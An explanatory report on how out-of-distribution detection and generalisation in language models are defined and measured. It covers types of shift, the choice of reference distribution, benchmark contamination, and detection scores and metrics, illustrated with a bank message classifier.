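# Out-of-distribution detection and generalisation in large language models: why they are measured separately and how each is tested

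## What the two tests ask

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a machine-learning system's ability to recognise that an input is unlike the data it learned from. OOD generalisation is its ability to do the task correctly on that input anyway. Researchers test the two separately because a system can manage either without the other. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) states in the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that "detection and generalization are not the same problem".

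Suppose a bank uses a language model to sort customers' messages about transfers under three labels: make a transfer, cancel a transfer, and trace a late transfer. The model was trained on messages in standard English, such as "I would like to make a transfer." A customer in Glasgow types "Gonnae send fifty quid tae ma maw" (will you send fifty pounds to my mother). The wording is unlike anything in the training messages, but one of the labels is correct, and the bank wants the model to choose it. Another customer types "What is in my bank accounts?" This is ordinary English, but none of the three labels fits, so the bank wants the system to flag the message and pass it on instead of choosing a label. The two messages in standard English appear in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023), which took them from CLINC150, a public collection of user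 requests.

*Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a classifier of this sort at a bank in Malaysia, which routes each message to a payment, inquiry or FAQ service. Its developers trained it on about 100,000 examples full of typos, informal phrasing and mixed languages. Whether a text is out of distribution depends on the data it is compared with, so a message in two languages would be unusual for the imaginary bank above but not for this classifier.

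### The model's working parts

Four terms recur in the rest of this report. In pre-training, developers train a model on a very large body of unlabelled text, now usually by having it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples, such as labelled bank messages, to prepare it for a particular job. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses internally to represent a piece of text. Token probabilities are the chances that the model assigns to each possible next token, given the text so far.

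A model that predicts tokens has no built-in list of labels, and *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that many detection methods presuppose one. Liu and colleagues worked around this by fine-tuning the model to write the label's name after the message. They could then measure the embedding of the last token, which represented the whole message, and the probability of the first token of each label's name, such as "posi" for "positive".

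### Distributions and shifts

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible pair of input and label. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write it as P(X,Y), where X is the input and Y the label. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, use the same definition for text. The reference distribution is the one a tester treats as normal for the model; here it consists of transfer messages in standard English. Inputs from it are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). The reference distribution is much harder to specify for a general-purpose chatbot, and *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that the definition of OOD data can be less clear-cut in language than elsewhere.

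The Glasgow message is a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs change in style, source or topic but the task and its labels still apply. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text together, defines this strictly as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The balance question is a case of semantic shift, in which the inputs need a label that the reference distribution did not contain. In the strict version, the old and new sets of labels do not overlap.

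The terms vary enough between papers to confuse readers. Yang and colleagues write semantic shift as a change in P(Y), though their text makes clear that they mean labels absent from the training data. Read literally, the formula would also cover a week in which cancellations triple after a computer failure, even though every message still belongs to a known class. Valdenegro-Toro counts new classes as "feature shift", his name for covariate shift. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) uses "background shift" instead for text. It divides the features of a text into semantic ones, which vary with the label, and background ones, which do not. Between film reviews and book reviews, for example, "movie" changes to "book", but words of praise such as "best" remain. Its example of semantic shift is a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers.

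Real messages can shift in both ways at once, as a balance question in Scots would. Yang and colleagues hold that a model should then detect the semantic shift while remaining robust to the covariate shift.

OOD inputs also differ in how far they are from the ID data. Liu and colleagues call an input near-OOD if it comes from the same domain as the ID data but belongs to a different class, and far-OOD if it comes from another domain. The balance question is near-OOD for the transfer classifier, and "Who was the first American in space?" is far-OOD. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a software library for building text classifiers, uses four grades of distance, from withheld classes of the same general category to computer-generated gibberish.

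The distinction matters because near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect than far-OOD ones. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) measured the gap on banking requests in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* They withheld five of fifteen banking intents from training, including balance questions, and chose ones that resembled some of the remaining ten. For far-OOD inputs they used general off-topic requests; of a hundred they checked, only four were related to banking. RoBERTa, a small model by current standards, was trained on five examples per intent and flagged 97% of the off-topic requests but 78% of the withheld banking ones. Its accuracy on the ten remaining intents was 84% in both tests. Because the result comes from older models and very little training data, the direction of the gap is more informative than the exact percentages.

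### Scores, thresholds and accuracy

A detector consists of an OOD score and a threshold. The score s(x) should be higher for stranger inputs, and the detector flags x if s(x) is greater than the threshold γ and accepts it otherwise. The best-known score, from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), is based on the highest probability that a classifier gives to any label. Subtracting that probability from 1 gives a score that should be higher for stranger inputs.

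In an invented example, the model gives its top label a probability of 0.96 on a standard transfer request, 0.70 on the Glasgow message and 0.60 on the balance question. The scores are 0.04, 0.30 and 0.40. With a threshold of 0.2, the detector flags both unusual messages and so holds up the Glasgow customer, whose request the model may have labelled correctly. With a threshold of 0.35, it flags only the balance question. If the model had given its wrong label on the balance question a probability of 0.90, that message would have scored 0.10, and no threshold could have flagged it without also flagging the Glasgow message.

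Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 99 messages in 100 are about transfers, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR95 fixes a threshold, and papers define it in two ways. For Liu and colleagues, who call it FAR@95, it is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* uses almost the same name for the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two figures can differ a good deal for the same detector.

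A generalisation test measures how well a model performs on shifted data, and needs no detection score or threshold. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, define the goal as the lowest expected loss on a test distribution that differs from the training distribution. If each wrong label counts as a loss of 1 and each right one as 0, this is the same as the highest expected accuracy. For a classifier f and a second distribution Q with the same labels, expected accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y when the pair (x, y) comes from Q. The tester estimates it by counting correct answers, which requires a correct label for every shifted text. Yu and colleagues add that no model can generalise to data with no resemblance to its training data, so a tester has to state which shifts the model should withstand.

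| | OOD detection | OOD generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Bank example | The balance question | The transfer request in Scots |
| Output | An OOD score, then "flag" or "accept" | A task label, such as "make a transfer" |
| Labels the tester needs | Whether each text is ID or OOD | The correct task label for each shifted text |
| Usual metric | AUROC or FPR95 | Accuracy or F1 on the shifted texts, often beside the ID figure |
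| Success | OOD texts score higher than ID texts | Task labels stay correct despite the shift |

The dialect half of the example has a close counterpart in Arabic. In a competition reported in *AraFinNLP 2024*, Malaysha, El-Haj and colleagues (2024) asked teams to sort bank queries into 77 intents. They supplied training queries in Modern Standard Arabic and Palestinian Arabic, then tested on those two varieties plus Moroccan, Saudi and Tunisian. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026), a later review, therefore treats the task as transfer between varieties. The team that led on development data in the two familiar varieties had an F1 of 0.985 there (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken labels), but scored 0.821 on the test and came fifth.

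That average probably understates the drop, since 47% of the test queries were in the familiar varieties. If the team still scored 0.985 on those, it scored about 0.68 on the new dialects. The winners scored 0.877 after adding more dialects to their training data. That is sensible for a bank, but it makes the test less out-of-distribution for their system.

### Which response is the right one

Models are usually expected to flag a semantic shift and handle a covariate shift. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) follow this convention in *The Best of Both Worlds*, where they test image classifiers by measuring accuracy on covariate-shifted images and FPR95 on images from unknown classes. They report the two separately partly because training a model to be unsure about unknown classes can also make it unsure about known classes that look unfamiliar.

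The convention has exceptions, which depend on how serious a mistake would be. Yang and colleagues also define detection as finding the inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Whoever deploys the model decides which inputs it should not generalize to. The paper's examples include medical image classifiers that should refuse any scan that deviates from the training data, even one showing a familiar disease. A bank could reasonably do the same and have a clerk confirm every transfer request in an unfamiliar dialect. Flagging the Glasgow message would then be correct. Readers therefore learn little from an AUROC unless they know which inputs the tester counted as OOD and why.

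The convention is even harder to apply to open-ended systems. *AP-OOD* gives the example of a model that summarises news articles and receives a cooking recipe. It treats the recipe as an input to flag, so that the system can tell the user it cannot produce an output. But many language models could summarise the recipe quite well, and on that view it is only a covariate shift. Without a fixed list of labels, semantic shift has to mean that an input requires an ability outside the reference distribution, and people can disagree about where one ability ends. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also counts new tools, laws and prompt styles as possible shifts for language models, and treats a benchmark's scoring rule as part of its distribution.

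### Neighbouring problems

Outlier detection looks for unusual items within a single body of data. An analyst might search last year's message log for entries that differ from the majority. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) explains that such a method has access to all the observations at once, whereas an OOD detector learns from one set and then judges new inputs. The two can also disagree about the same message. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that an outlier may be a rare item from the training distribution. For example, a request to transfer one penny to Greenland is odd, but it is still a transfer request in standard English.

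Adversarial robustness concerns inputs deliberately altered to cause an error, for instance when a fraudster inserts stray characters so that the classifier mistakes a transfer for a cancellation. Adversarial examples are formally a kind of covariate shift, and Yang and colleagues list them as such. But testing adversarial robustness means searching for the most damaging input an attacker could construct, while testing generalisation means averaging performance over inputs that ordinary users might send. Hendrycks and Gimpel left adversarial examples to a separate paper, and much of the detection literature has kept that division.

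### Two lines of research

The detection test is about ten years old. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining its name and showing how to evaluate detectors on existing datasets. Their text experiments did not yet separate the types of shift. In one, a classifier of film reviews was tested on product reviews, to which its labels "positive" and "negative" still applied, and the AUROC was 0.95. In another, a classifier of newsgroup posts was tested on posts about five subjects withheld from training, and the AUROC was 0.75. Both counted as OOD detection, though today the first would more often be used to test generalisation. Research on generalisation developed separately, under the name of domain shift. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to work by Blitzer and colleagues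 in 2007 and by Torralba and Efros in 2011. Lang and colleagues distinguish two branches: domain adaptation, in which developers may train on unlabelled data from the new domain, and domain generalisation, in which they have no data from it beforehand. According to the Gemini paper, large-scale pre-training has since made models more robust to such shifts, but modern language models still perform poorly under some of them, including very long inputs and many-turn conversations.

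## Deciding what counts as in-distribution for a language model

The tester must choose a reference distribution before running either test, because that choice determines which results count as correct. Suppose a detector for a bank's assistant flags a hundred questions about account balances. If the reference distribution is the transfer messages that the bank used for fine-tuning, the detector has correctly flagged a hundred OOD inputs. If it is everything the bank wants the assistant to handle, including balance questions, all hundred flags are false alarms.

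For a small classifier trained from scratch, the reference distribution is the training set, which anyone with the file can read. Song, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *LUNA*, give two reasons why the reference distribution is harder to choose for large language models. Their training data are often secret or too large to explore, and one model can do so many tasks that measures of shift built around a single task no longer fit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, add that developers train these models in several stages, each with its own data. Pre-training is usually followed by supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with responses, then post-training on data such as people's preferences between answers, and sometimes more fine-tuning for a particular job.

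### The possible reference distributions

Wang and colleagues therefore define OOD separately for each training stage. Stage k has a data distribution D(k), and an input x is OOD for that stage if it is unlikely under D(k), for instance because its probability falls below a threshold τ(k). Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format, which can be ID for pre-training but OOD for supervised fine-tuning. A model that gets it wrong has failed to follow the instruction, but it may still be able to write the code.

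An operator who deploys a model adds another candidate, namely the scope set by its standing instructions. Suppose the imaginary bank tells its assistant to help with transfers, fees and balances. The same message can then be ID or OOD depending on the column:

| Message | Pre-training corpus | Fine-tuning set of transfer messages | Scope set by the bank's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would like to make a transfer." | ID | ID | ID |
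| "What is in my bank accounts?" | ID | OOD | ID |
| "Who was the first American in space?" | ID | OOD | OOD |
| A question about a fee introduced last week | ID in wording, OOD in facts | OOD | ID |

The entries for the pre-training corpus are guesses because the bank has never seen that corpus, although they are fairly safe ones. Wang and colleagues call a reference distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if there is no sample. The bank's fine-tuning set is fully observable, but the pre-training data of commercial models is often partially observable or unobservable.

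The scope of a deployment is harder to define than a set of training examples. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out that the distribution of prompts a model should handle depends on how people use it, whereas most benchmarks weight every prompt equally. In their illustration, seven of a benchmark's twelve prompts are about mathematics, so the model that is best at mathematics comes first. Reweighting the prompts in real benchmarks changed scores by as much as 10% and moved models by as many as five places in a ranking of up to 14. Those models are now old, but the problem comes from averaging and does not depend on their age. If a bank tests its assistant on equal numbers of transfer and balance questions, but nine in ten customers ask about transfers, the average score will be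 misleading.

Researchers often avoid the difficulty by choosing a much narrower reference distribution. In one task from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), the model is told to pretend it does not know the Harry Potter books, then asked which book a passage comes from. Prompts with passages of 10 to 64 words count as ID, while those with a 128-word passage or a reworded question count as OOD. The model very probably saw the novels in pre-training, so OOD here means only that the prompt differs from a stated set of prompts. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) also notes that web-scale training has blurred the boundary between ID and OOD, and aims to detect inputs outside a chosen domain. It uses a small auxiliary model that tracks how the language model's internal activity changes from layer to layer.

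The right reference distribution depends on the claim being tested. The fine-tuning set is a sensible reference for testing whether what the model learned in fine-tuning carries over to new messages, and the deployment's scope is the natural one for deciding which inputs to flag. A tester needs the pre-training corpus only for the stronger claim that the model can do something that did not appear in its training data in any form.

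### Finding inputs that are really new

That stronger claim is difficult to support. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that pre-training affects OOD performance in two opposite ways. It covers more of the inputs that users might send, but it can also make a model look robust only because the benchmark resembles the pre-training data. Yu and colleagues explain that if a fine-tuned model does badly on a test, the drop reflects the difference between the test data and all of the model's training data, including the pre-training data. One remedy they describe is to train every model from scratch. This removes the effect of pre-training, but it is expensive and doesn't test the pre-trained model that people will actually use.

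An easier approach is to use material from after the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end. Song and colleagues describe researchers who collected texts published after, for example, 2022 to test a system whose developer gave 2021 as the cutoff. TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark, similarly uses product reviews written in 2023 as new data. If the stated cutoff is right and covers every stage of training, the model did not train on those exact texts.

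A date after the model's training cutoff does not establish that a text's content is new. If someone writes "I would like to make a transfer" tomorrow, the sentence will still closely resemble sentences in the training data. For texts about recent events, the model may lack facts that it could not supply by generalising. Wang and colleagues argue that adjusting a model cannot help when the answer depends on information found neither in its parameters nor in the data used to adjust it. A wrong answer about last week's fee is therefore weak evidence of how well the model generalises.

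New test material also may not stay out-of-distribution once it is published. Yu and colleagues give the example of ObjectNet, a set of photographs that its makers took specially, with unusual angles and backgrounds, so that no image classifier could have trained on them. Classifiers trained on the standard ImageNet collection did far worse on it. But anyone assembling a later training set could collect the ObjectNet photographs from the web, just as they could collect any published text.

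### Searching the training data

When developers publish their training data, a tester can search it for the test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (competition programming), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MuSR (reasoning about stories). They covered all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text.

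The researchers looked for two forms of contamination, which is the presence of test material in training data. An exact duplicate contains the test item word for word. A semantic duplicate is a training text that may look quite different, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does the same job. The researchers computed an embedding for each text and picked out the training texts closest to each test item. For the two programming benchmarks, they had another language model judge up to 100 close matches per item from each training dataset.

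| Benchmark | What the search found in Olmo 3's training data |
|---|---|
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates of 100% of test items |
| CodeForces | Semantic duplicates of 75.9% of test items |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of test items |
| MuSR | No duplicates |

Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data for contamination, and they have since corrected the ZebraLogic error. Filters usually look for matching strings, such as a shared run of 13 words, so they miss reworded copies. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the semantic duplicates they had found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters combined removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

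The share for CodeForces is probably too low, since the search covered so little of the pre-training data and the judge missed some duplicates that people had identified. Not every semantic duplicate should necessarily count as contamination. Flattening a list, for example, is a routine exercise that is likely to appear somewhere in 260 gigabytes of text. If the training data contains a reworded version of a test item, the item can still test whether a model copes with new wording (a covariate shift), but it cannot show that the model can solve an unfamiliar problem.

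The researchers also measured whether duplicates raise scores. They split MuSR's questions in half and fine-tuned three models on ordinary data mixed with reworded versions of the questions in one half. Each question had four reworded versions per 10,000 training examples, a rate they had estimated from the MBPP search. On the other half, whose questions had no duplicates in the mix, all three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than the same models fine-tuned on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse during training, from 57.4% to 51.0%. Deleting the test items that have duplicates therefore does not make the remaining items clean, because the model may have learned the benchmark's style of problem from those duplicates.

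Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on non-duplicate texts with embeddings close to those of MuSR questions barely changed its MuSR score. When the procedure was repeated for ZebraLogic, accuracy fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. A tester who discards every test item with a close neighbour in the training data may therefore discard good items.

Searching the training data can prove that a test item is present but can hardly ever prove that it is absent. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can search the data at all. Researchers usually then examine the model for signs that it has memorised the test, but Spiesberger and colleagues note that such methods typically depend on matching strings and are unlikely to detect semantic duplicates. The results can also be inconclusive.

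### Building new inputs

A researcher can control the training data from the start instead of searching for contamination. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with a small model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4. The stories should contain almost no spelling mistakes. The researchers then put a single typo into a chosen percentage of the words, keeping each word's length the same. The percentage sets the size of the shift. The model reads text one character at a time, because an ordinary tokeniser might split a misspelt word into different pieces, which would introduce a second change.

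A story full of typos is clearly out-of-distribution for this model, but in-distribution for a model trained on the web, where typos are common. The control that makes the experiment clean therefore also limits how far its results apply to commercial chatbots.

Even complete knowledge of the training data does not settle which inputs count as new. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a GPT-2 model trained only on numerical functions built from cosine curves of the form ψₖ(x) = cos(kπx)/√2, for x between 0 and 1. When all the training functions were multiples of ψ₁ and the test functions also included ψ₂ and ψ₃, the model's error grew as the test functions moved away from the training ones. With another set of training data, the error stayed negligible even in regions where the training distribution had zero probability density.

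The paper's hypothesis is that the test functions in the second case lay in the span of the training functions, meaning they could be produced by scaling and adding training functions. If a model is trained on multiples of ψ₁ and multiples of ψ₂, but never on a mixture, then ψ₁ + ψ₂ has zero density under the training distribution yet lies within the span. It is OOD if the term covers everything that never occurs in training, but not if it covers only what isn't a combination of things that do. Much of the argument about whether OOD is a useful idea for language models comes from this difference in definition.

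Testers can also alter problems that the model probably knows. Song and colleagues, who wanted to avoid benchmarks that go out of date, used sentences from film reviews rewritten in a Shakespearean style. The tester knows exactly what has changed and can reuse the original labels, provided that the rewriting has not obscured whether the reviewer liked the film. The rewritten sentences differ from the original reviews, but they may still be in-distribution for the model, because its pre-training data surely includes Shakespeare.

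Changing a problem's rules goes further than changing its style. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Podcast: Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* (2026) recommended small rule changes instead of extreme tests such as inventing a new theory, and cited work by Melanie Mitchell and collaborators in which language models did poorly on letter-string puzzles with an altered alphabet. If the alphabet now begins "d, a, q", for instance, the letter after "a" is "q", and a model that follows the usual order will wrongly answer "b". Such puzzles may be harder for people too, so testers need to compare the model's drop in score with people's before attributing it to novelty.

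Altered problems do not stay new for long either. The blogger shash42 argues in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that developers no longer need the test items, because they can produce similar training data from a description of the benchmark. On this view, even a regularly refreshed benchmark fails unless the kind of problem also changes unpredictably. Spiesberger and colleagues are more hopeful about refreshed benchmarks, but claim only that these are harder to duplicate.

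### Whether OOD still means anything

Some people conclude that the term "in-distribution" has lost its use for models trained on much of the web. The discussion under a LessWrong post of excerpts from a March 2026 podcast shows why. In the podcast, Jeremy Howard, who did early work on language models, said that they combine familiar ideas well but fail outside their training distribution, which he reported seeing several times a day in research work. One example in the excerpts was a C compiler that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written in the programming language Rust. Howard did not count this as going outside the distribution, since the training data included existing compilers and Rust code.

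One commenter objected that if every recombination of existing text counts as in-distribution, however abstract, it is hard to say what would be out-of-distribution. Anyone can call a failure OOD afterwards, but the commenter wrote that this "explains nothing unless the failures can be predicted in advance". Another argued that any real task resembles the training data in some respects and differs from it in others, so nobody can tell which respect caused a failure. A further LessWrong comment, *Do we have good reason to think this particular deficit is unable to be remedied?*, compares the phrase "outside the training distribution" to the complement of a set, which has no meaning until someone names the larger set. Until someone does, the phrase can cover anything from a slight variation on the training data to every ability that people have and models lack.

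Wang and colleagues argue instead that OOD remains meaningful as long as researchers say which stage of training they are comparing an input with. They want benchmarks to label each input with the reference distribution it departs from. Naming that distribution addresses the complaint about the missing larger set, and it lets a tester make the prediction the first commenter asked for, by fixing the reference and the OOD inputs before running the model.

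The reply works less well for pre-training data. A tester cannot tell whether p(x) is below τ(k) without a usable sample from D(k), and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample is often unavailable for commercial models. So the critics are largely right about the looser usage, in which OOD means "unlike anything the model has ever seen", because nobody can check it. But they have not shown that it is wrong to call a balance question OOD relative to a file of transfer messages, and most experiments called OOD testing make this narrower kind of comparison with a specified dataset.

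Others would keep the idea but drop the sharp boundary. shash42 proposes treating generalisation as how far a model can correctly extrapolate from its training data, and some researchers already sort test items into bins by their distance from that data. *Contextures* (2025) assumes that pre-training data and later data always differ, and argues that for models of this type it is enough to study subpopulation shift, in which groups already present in the training data become more or less common. The Glasgow message fits this description well, because Scots is a tiny fraction of the web but might be a large fraction of one branch's messages.

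Spiesberger and colleagues also raise a practical objection to their own work. Developers may not need OOD generalisation if they can include every common task in the training data, and the usefulness of current models suggests that they have already included many of them. The researchers accept this point but reply that developers should then say openly that they no longer keep training and test data separate. They add that even perfect interpolation between known examples may not be equivalent in practice to OOD generalisation.

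### What a test report has to state

A reader can interpret a result only if the report states the reference set, the kind of shift and the evidence that the inputs are new. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), part of the GenBench project, offers an "evaluation card" for recording much of this. The card has five entries: the motivation for the test, the type of generalisation, the type of shift, the source of the shift and its locus. The source may be natural differences between collections of text, an artificial split of one collection, or text generated for the purpose. The locus is the pair of distributions being compared, such as fine-tuning data and test data, or pre-training data and test data.

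Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" on the card to mean that the correct label for the same input changes. For example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. The card was designed for generalisation tests and has no entry for an input that the system ought to reject, so a detection report has to describe semantic shift separately.

In a 2022 review, Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments from 449 papers. Their most useful category is perhaps "assumed shift", for studies in which researchers say that the test data differ from the training data but neither check this nor cite earlier research to support it. The share of assumed shifts had grown in recent years. Hupkes and colleagues suspected that the main cause was the use of huge and often private training corpora, which is still common.

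Testers who claim that test data is new to a model should report either the model version and its stated training cutoff, or which datasets they searched, how much of them they covered, and whether the search could find reworded duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If a model improves on the main benchmark but not on the second, it may have learned little beyond the main benchmark.

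For the Glasgow messages, a short statement would be adequate. The reference set is the bank's fine-tuning file of transfer messages in standard English. The shift is a naturally occurring covariate shift in dialect between the fine-tuning data and the test data. A search of the whole file found no messages in Scots. The bank does not know how much Scots was in the model's pre-training data and makes no claim about it.

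## Testing detection from a model's internal scores

Most detection tests compute an OOD score from a model's embeddings or token probabilities. The tester scores a set of ID texts and a set of OOD texts, then measures how well the scores separate the two sets. Using the detector afterwards also requires choosing a threshold.

Lang and colleagues list three sources of OOD texts. The first is datasets that include texts people wrote or labelled as OOD, such as CLINC150, which covers 150 intents (kinds of request to a digital assistant) and adds 1,200 requests that fit none of them. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) uses a version whose test portion has 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope requests. A tester can also withhold some classes of an ordinary dataset, as the imaginary bank would if it fine-tuned on transfers and tested on balance questions. The easiest option is to borrow texts from another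 dataset. Many papers use 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts sorted by topic, as ID and take film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), sentence pairs from tests of logical inference (RTE and MNLI) or image captions (Multi30K) as OOD.

Texts taken from another dataset are usually the easiest OOD inputs to detect. A newsgroup post differs from a one-line film review in topic, length and layout, and a detector that responds to any of these differences will do well. The bank would learn more from testing on intents withheld from training, because most of its real OOD messages will also be from people asking about their money.

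The threshold should come from ID texts not used to fit the detector. The usual rule, which *AP-OOD* follows, is to accept 95% of them. If the bank scores 1,000 held-out transfer messages and sorts them from the most ordinary to the strangest, the threshold γ is the score of the 950th. The rule needs no OOD texts, which helps because the bank cannot know what customers will ask next. In tests on image classifiers, *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) found that two popular detectors improved when their settings were tuned on OOD samples. Such results may overstate how well a detector will handle unknown inputs.

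### Measuring the separation

Suppose a detector gives five ID messages the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four OOD messages the scores 0.35, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. There are 20 ways to pair an OOD message with an ID message. The OOD message at 0.35 scores higher than three of the five ID messages, the one at 0.6 scores higher than four, and the other two score higher than all five. The OOD message therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85.

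The same nine scores give two values of FPR95, depending on whether the 95% refers to ID or OOD messages. To accept at least 95% of the ID messages, the detector has to accept all five, so γ is 0.7. It then also accepts two of the four OOD messages, those at 0.35 and 0.6, so FPR95 is 50%. To catch at least 95% of the OOD messages, the detector has to catch all four, so γ must be just below 0.35. It then wrongly flags two of the five ID messages, those at 0.4 and 0.7, so FPR95 is 40%.

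*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) and *AP-OOD* report the error rate on OOD texts. Tajwar and colleagues report the error rate on ID images, which they call FNR@95. They note that earlier work called the same quantity FPR@95 because it counted OOD as the positive class. If the strangest ID message had scored 0.95 instead of 0.7, the error rate on OOD messages would have been 100%, while the error rate on ID messages would have stayed at 40%.

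AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of a detector's flags that are correct does. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 messages, of which 1% are OOD, and the detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It raises 95 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 16% of its flags are correct. If there were equal numbers of ID and OOD messages, as in many tests, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half of the flags at the bank to be correct.

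When one class is rare, researchers often also report AUPR, which averages the share of flags that are correct as the detector catches more of the OOD inputs. In one test by Uppaal and colleagues, a detector picked out SST-2 reviews from IMDB reviews with an AUROC of 0.893 but an AUPR of only 0.231, which suggests that the test contained far more ID than OOD reviews.

### Scores from labels and embeddings

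Hendrycks and Gimpel's score, s(x) = 1 − maxᵢ p(yᵢ | x), usually goes by the name of maximum softmax probability (MSP). The model computes p(yᵢ | x), the probability of label i, from raw numbers called logits, zᵢ, by the softmax formula p(yᵢ | x) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The energy score uses the logits directly:

s(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ).

The MSP and energy scores can disagree because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a message has the logits 10, 8 and 8 for the bank's three labels, the top label's probability is 0.79. A message with the logits 2, 0 and 0 has the same probabilities and so the same MSP score. Its energy score is −2.2, against −10.2 for the first message, so only the energy score rates the second message as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

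Distance scores ignore the labels' probabilities and compare a text's embedding h(x) with the embeddings of ID texts. The Mahalanobis score is

s(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average embedding of ID class c and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much ID embeddings vary in each direction. Suppose that an embedding had just two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A text 2 units from the average along the first number scores (2/2)² = 1. A text 2 units away along the second scores (2/0.5)² = 16, because ID texts rarely stray that far in that direction.

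The cosine score, which needs no covariance matrix, is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the text's embedding and that of any ID example. It therefore depends only on the embeddings' directions. Another common choice, kNN, scales all embeddings to the same length and takes the distance to the k-th nearest ID example.

Tajwar and colleagues built two small artificial datasets to show why neither approach is always better. In one, the OOD points lay far from every ID point and far from the boundary between the two ID classes. The classifier was more confident about them than about the ID points, so MSP had an AUROC of 0 and a distance score had an AUROC of 1. In the other, the OOD points lay close to the boundary, with a few stray ID points nearby. There, MSP had an AUROC of 1 and the distance score had one of 0.325. On 16 pairs of real image datasets, no detector was best on every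 pair. Mahalanobis distance did better than a refined version of MSP on 12 pairs with all the ID training data, but on only 3 with a tenth of it.

### Results on LLaMA and RoBERTa

Liu and colleagues compared these scores on LLaMA, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, at four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. They first tested frozen models, without fine-tuning, and used ID texts only to compute the scores. For far-OOD tests, the ID texts were film reviews from SST-2 or posts from 20 Newsgroups, and the OOD texts came from other datasets. For near-OOD tests, they treated half of the intents in CLINC150's banking requests as ID and the other half as OOD, and did the same with its travel requests. The table gives the AUROC.

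| ID texts | Score | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (far-OOD) | Mahalanobis | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| | MSP | 0.905 | 0.939 | 0.881 | 0.776 |
| 20 Newsgroups (far-OOD) | Mahalanobis | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| | MSP | 0.441 | 0.622 | 0.533 | 0.616 |
| Banking (near-OOD) | Mahalanobis | 0.896 | 0.905 | 0.895 | 0.951 |
| | MSP | 0.720 | 0.739 | 0.733 | 0.823 |
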